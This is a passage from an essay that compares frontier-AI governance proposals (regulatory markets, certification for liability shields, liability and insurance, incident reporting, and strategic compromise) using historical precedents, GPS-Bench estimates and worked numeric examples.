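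The greatest danger is that private regulators will lower their standards to win customers. Clark and Hadfield's main cautionary example is credit rating agencies. From the 1930s, US regulators used private ratings to decide which bonds banks could buy. In the 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead of the investors who used the ratings. The government exercised little control over the ratings, and two agencies came to dominate the market. So many rules relied on their ratings that a threat to withdraw their official status was hard to believe. In the 2008 financial crisis, whole classes of securities suddenly fell from the highest rating to junk.

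The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, had a different cause. The US aviation authority had delegated checks to Boeing's own employees. An independent regulator would remove that conflict of interest, but it would still need supervision. A 2015 government inquiry found that one inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing safety work for the authority and had reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year.

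Medical device regulation offers a more hopeful precedent. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit by an approved private organisation, and officials observe some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield argue that an auditor that captures one government is unlikely to capture five, though they thought it was too early to say how well the program worked.

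A limit on each regulator's market share would keep any regulator from becoming too important to punish. But because there are so few frontier developers, the limit might force a company to leave the most competent regulator. The government could also start with a field that has many companies and frequent, measurable accidents, such as commercial drones, which Clark and Hadfield use as their example. A regulatory market there would be easier to run and probably easier to adopt, but it would give no protection against the catastrophic risks of frontier models until the government extended it to those models.

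### Certification in return for a liability shield

Dean Ball proposes voluntary certification for AI developers in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over harm that customers cause by misusing their models.

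Ball wants the certificate to cover a company's practices as a whole, including models it uses only internally. He argues that a rule based on model size soon becomes outdated, because today's most advanced model will be ordinary in a few years. Several certifying bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the lowest standard.

The proposal may attract less industry opposition than a mandate, but a legislature still has to grant the liability shield. People injured through misuse would lose a chance at compensation, so they and their lawyers have reason to oppose it.

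A liability shield is valuable only to a developer that expects to be held liable. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year, and customers' misuse of its models causes $50 million of harm a year. If courts would make the developer pay for 30% of that harm, the shield saves it $15 million, so it doesn't seek certification. If they would make it pay for 60%, the shield saves it $30 million, so it does. A law that reduced liability for all developers, certified or not, would therefore also weaken the reason to seek certification.

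The legislature could make the shield partial. If certified developers still owed a fifth of their usual liability, joining would save them $24 million in the second case, more than the $20 million cost. The developer would keep a small financial reason to prevent misuse, and an injured person could recover something. Removing the shield when a developer hides evidence from its certifier would preserve more of that incentive where it matters most. With either change, the public gains only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of full liability would have.

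Open models are also a problem for certification. Ball lists monitoring for illegal use among the safeguards a certifier might encourage, but notes that developers of open models often can't do it. Requiring monitoring would exclude them from the shield, but without that requirement the shield would protect the developers with the least control over misuse.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) also offers a liability shield to make a much more demanding system acceptable. People affected by an AI agent would contribute to keeping it running or to halting it, with many small contributions outweighing one large one. The result would set the agent's computing budget. Chips would check for a signed licence, so an agent that lost its authorisation could not run. This could almost eliminate the compliance problem, but it makes adoption harder because companies would have to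 give outsiders the power to shut down their products.

Chandra and colleagues accept that a commercial platform may not want such a system, but a regulator could require it for some agents, or a cooperative of users could choose it. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm, for which a separately certified safety limit would override public support.

### Liability for harm

Liability can work without a new agency, since injured people can already sue under existing law. A statute that made it easier to hold AI developers responsible would face more resistance. GPS-Bench gives broad liability a 0.18 chance of adoption and a low effectiveness score, and the product of these two numbers is the lowest of the six measures.

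The proposal assumes that victims can identify the developer, prove fault where the law requires it, and collect what they are owed. These assumptions are plausible when a chatbot gives one person dangerous medical advice, but in the largest disasters victims could not collect in full because the damages would exceed what the developer could pay.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer can lose at most its $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million. Even if courts worked perfectly, a company that cared only about profit would spend a tenth of what it should to prevent the disaster.

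Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap. If the developer had to carry $200 billion of cover and the insurer priced the risk correctly, the premium would reflect an expected loss of $200 million a year. The insurer would also have reason to inspect the developer's safeguards. But it would have no record of past AI catastrophes to price from, and few insurers might offer so much cover. The requirement could then work as a ban on frontier development, and legislators would probably face the same opposition as they would to a licence.

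Legislators would have a better chance of passing a narrower law that makes developers liable for specific harms voters already fear, such as fraud with cloned voices. In a small comparison of 11 measures, GPS-Bench found that all three with strong public concern and low cost to industry had passed, while four of five with high costs and weak public concern had failed. GPS-Bench chose and coded the measures itself, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the progress of deepfake laws. A narrower law would, however, cover mostly small and frequent harms, for which developers can already afford to pay.

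### Transparency and incident reporting

California, New York and Illinois have all adopted frontier safety laws that rely partly on published plans or incident reports. There is therefore much stronger evidence that a legislature will require developers to publish plans or report incidents than that it will adopt licensing or a regulatory market. The industry objects less to these duties, because they let the developer decide whether to release a model.

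They also assume that developers will recognise and report their own failures. A company that never looks for a dangerous ability has nothing to report, and a company that does find one can argue that the incident was not serious enough to report. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who report dangers, so officials don't have to rely only on what executives choose to disclose. A clear definition of a reportable incident would also help, but it would miss dangers that nobody had thought to define.

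GPS-Bench uses the example of a law that requires developers to report serious incidents but gives the authority no power to respond. This is the law's main weakness, because a developer can report a problem and continue to offer the model. More detailed forms or a lower reporting threshold would not help, because the authority would learn more but still couldn't intervene. GPS-Bench recommends giving the authority the power to pause the model, revoke permission to use it or cut off its computing power.

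That repair makes the law harder to pass. Suppose a reporting duty has a 60% chance of adoption and would prevent 20% of the harm if adopted, for an expected reduction of 12%. Adding a power to pause models would raise the harm prevented to 60%, so the stronger law is the better proposal if its chance of adoption is above 20%. Its chance could be much lower than the reporting duty's, since New York dropped the RAISE Act's ban on releasing dangerous models before the final version.

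As a middle option, legislators could require an outside investigation within 30 days of a serious report, with the findings made public. The developer could still release the model, but customers, insurers and courts would know about the danger. This option lacks the protection of a compulsory pause and works badly if the harm happens within the 30 days. However, the investigator's report could help other rules work by supporting a lawsuit or showing an auditor where to look.

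### Does designing for feasibility entrench weak rules?

Critics can object that if advocates start by asking what will pass, they will end up defending rules too weak to matter. Once a weak law exists, legislators can say they have dealt with the problem, and companies that have paid to comply will resist another change. The veto model supports part of this objection, because a reluctant governor will accept less after a token rule has passed.

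Rankings like the one in GPS-Bench could also change which problems advocates work on. Its two highest-scoring measures deal with robocalls and election deepfakes, so a campaign that followed the ranking might win every vote without addressing catastrophic risk.

The objection is correct about token rules but much weaker against substantial compromises. In the most pessimistic case, any rule adopted now blocks improvement for ten years. Advocates who refuse to compromise have a 10% chance of getting the full rule at the start of each year, and once adopted it is worth 5 a year for the rest of the decade.

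| Strategy | Expected benefit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Adopt a token rule of strictness 0.1 now | 9.5 |
| Hold out for the full rule | 20.7 |
| Adopt a rule of strictness 0.5 now | 37.5 |

With these numbers, advocates should accept any rule with a strictness above about 0.23 and reject anything weaker. Holding out for the full rule would be better than accepting a strictness of 0.5 only if the full rule had more than about a 28% chance of passing each year. The comparison depends on the shape of the benefit curve, and a compromise that denied auditors access to the model itself might be worth nothing.

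Recent history doesn't settle whether weak rules block stronger ones. California passed SB 53 without an audit requirement and still had none a year later, as the critics would expect. But the state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill before SB 53 existed, which suggests that the opposition was already there. California's compromise also didn't stop Illinois from going further.

Advocates can also write a compromise so that it is easier to strengthen later. A law could schedule stricter duties in advance, as Illinois did with its audits. It could let officials pause a model, but only after an independent evaluator confirms a specified danger. Or it could expire after a few years so that legislators have to revisit it, though a deadlocked legislature might leave no rule at all.

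All of these provisions have drawbacks. Developers will see the future duties in the draft and oppose them now, so a law that starts weak and becomes strict may be almost as hard to pass as one that is strict from the start. Delaying the strict duties helps most when legislators and companies care much more about the next two years than about the following eight.

Advocates can also draft a strict bill before it has any chance of passing. If a disaster raised the chance of a licensing requirement even half as much as GPS-Bench estimates, legislators would want a bill within weeks. A draft that engineers and lawyers had already tested would probably be better than one written in a hurry, and working on it need not delay a compromise that could pass today.
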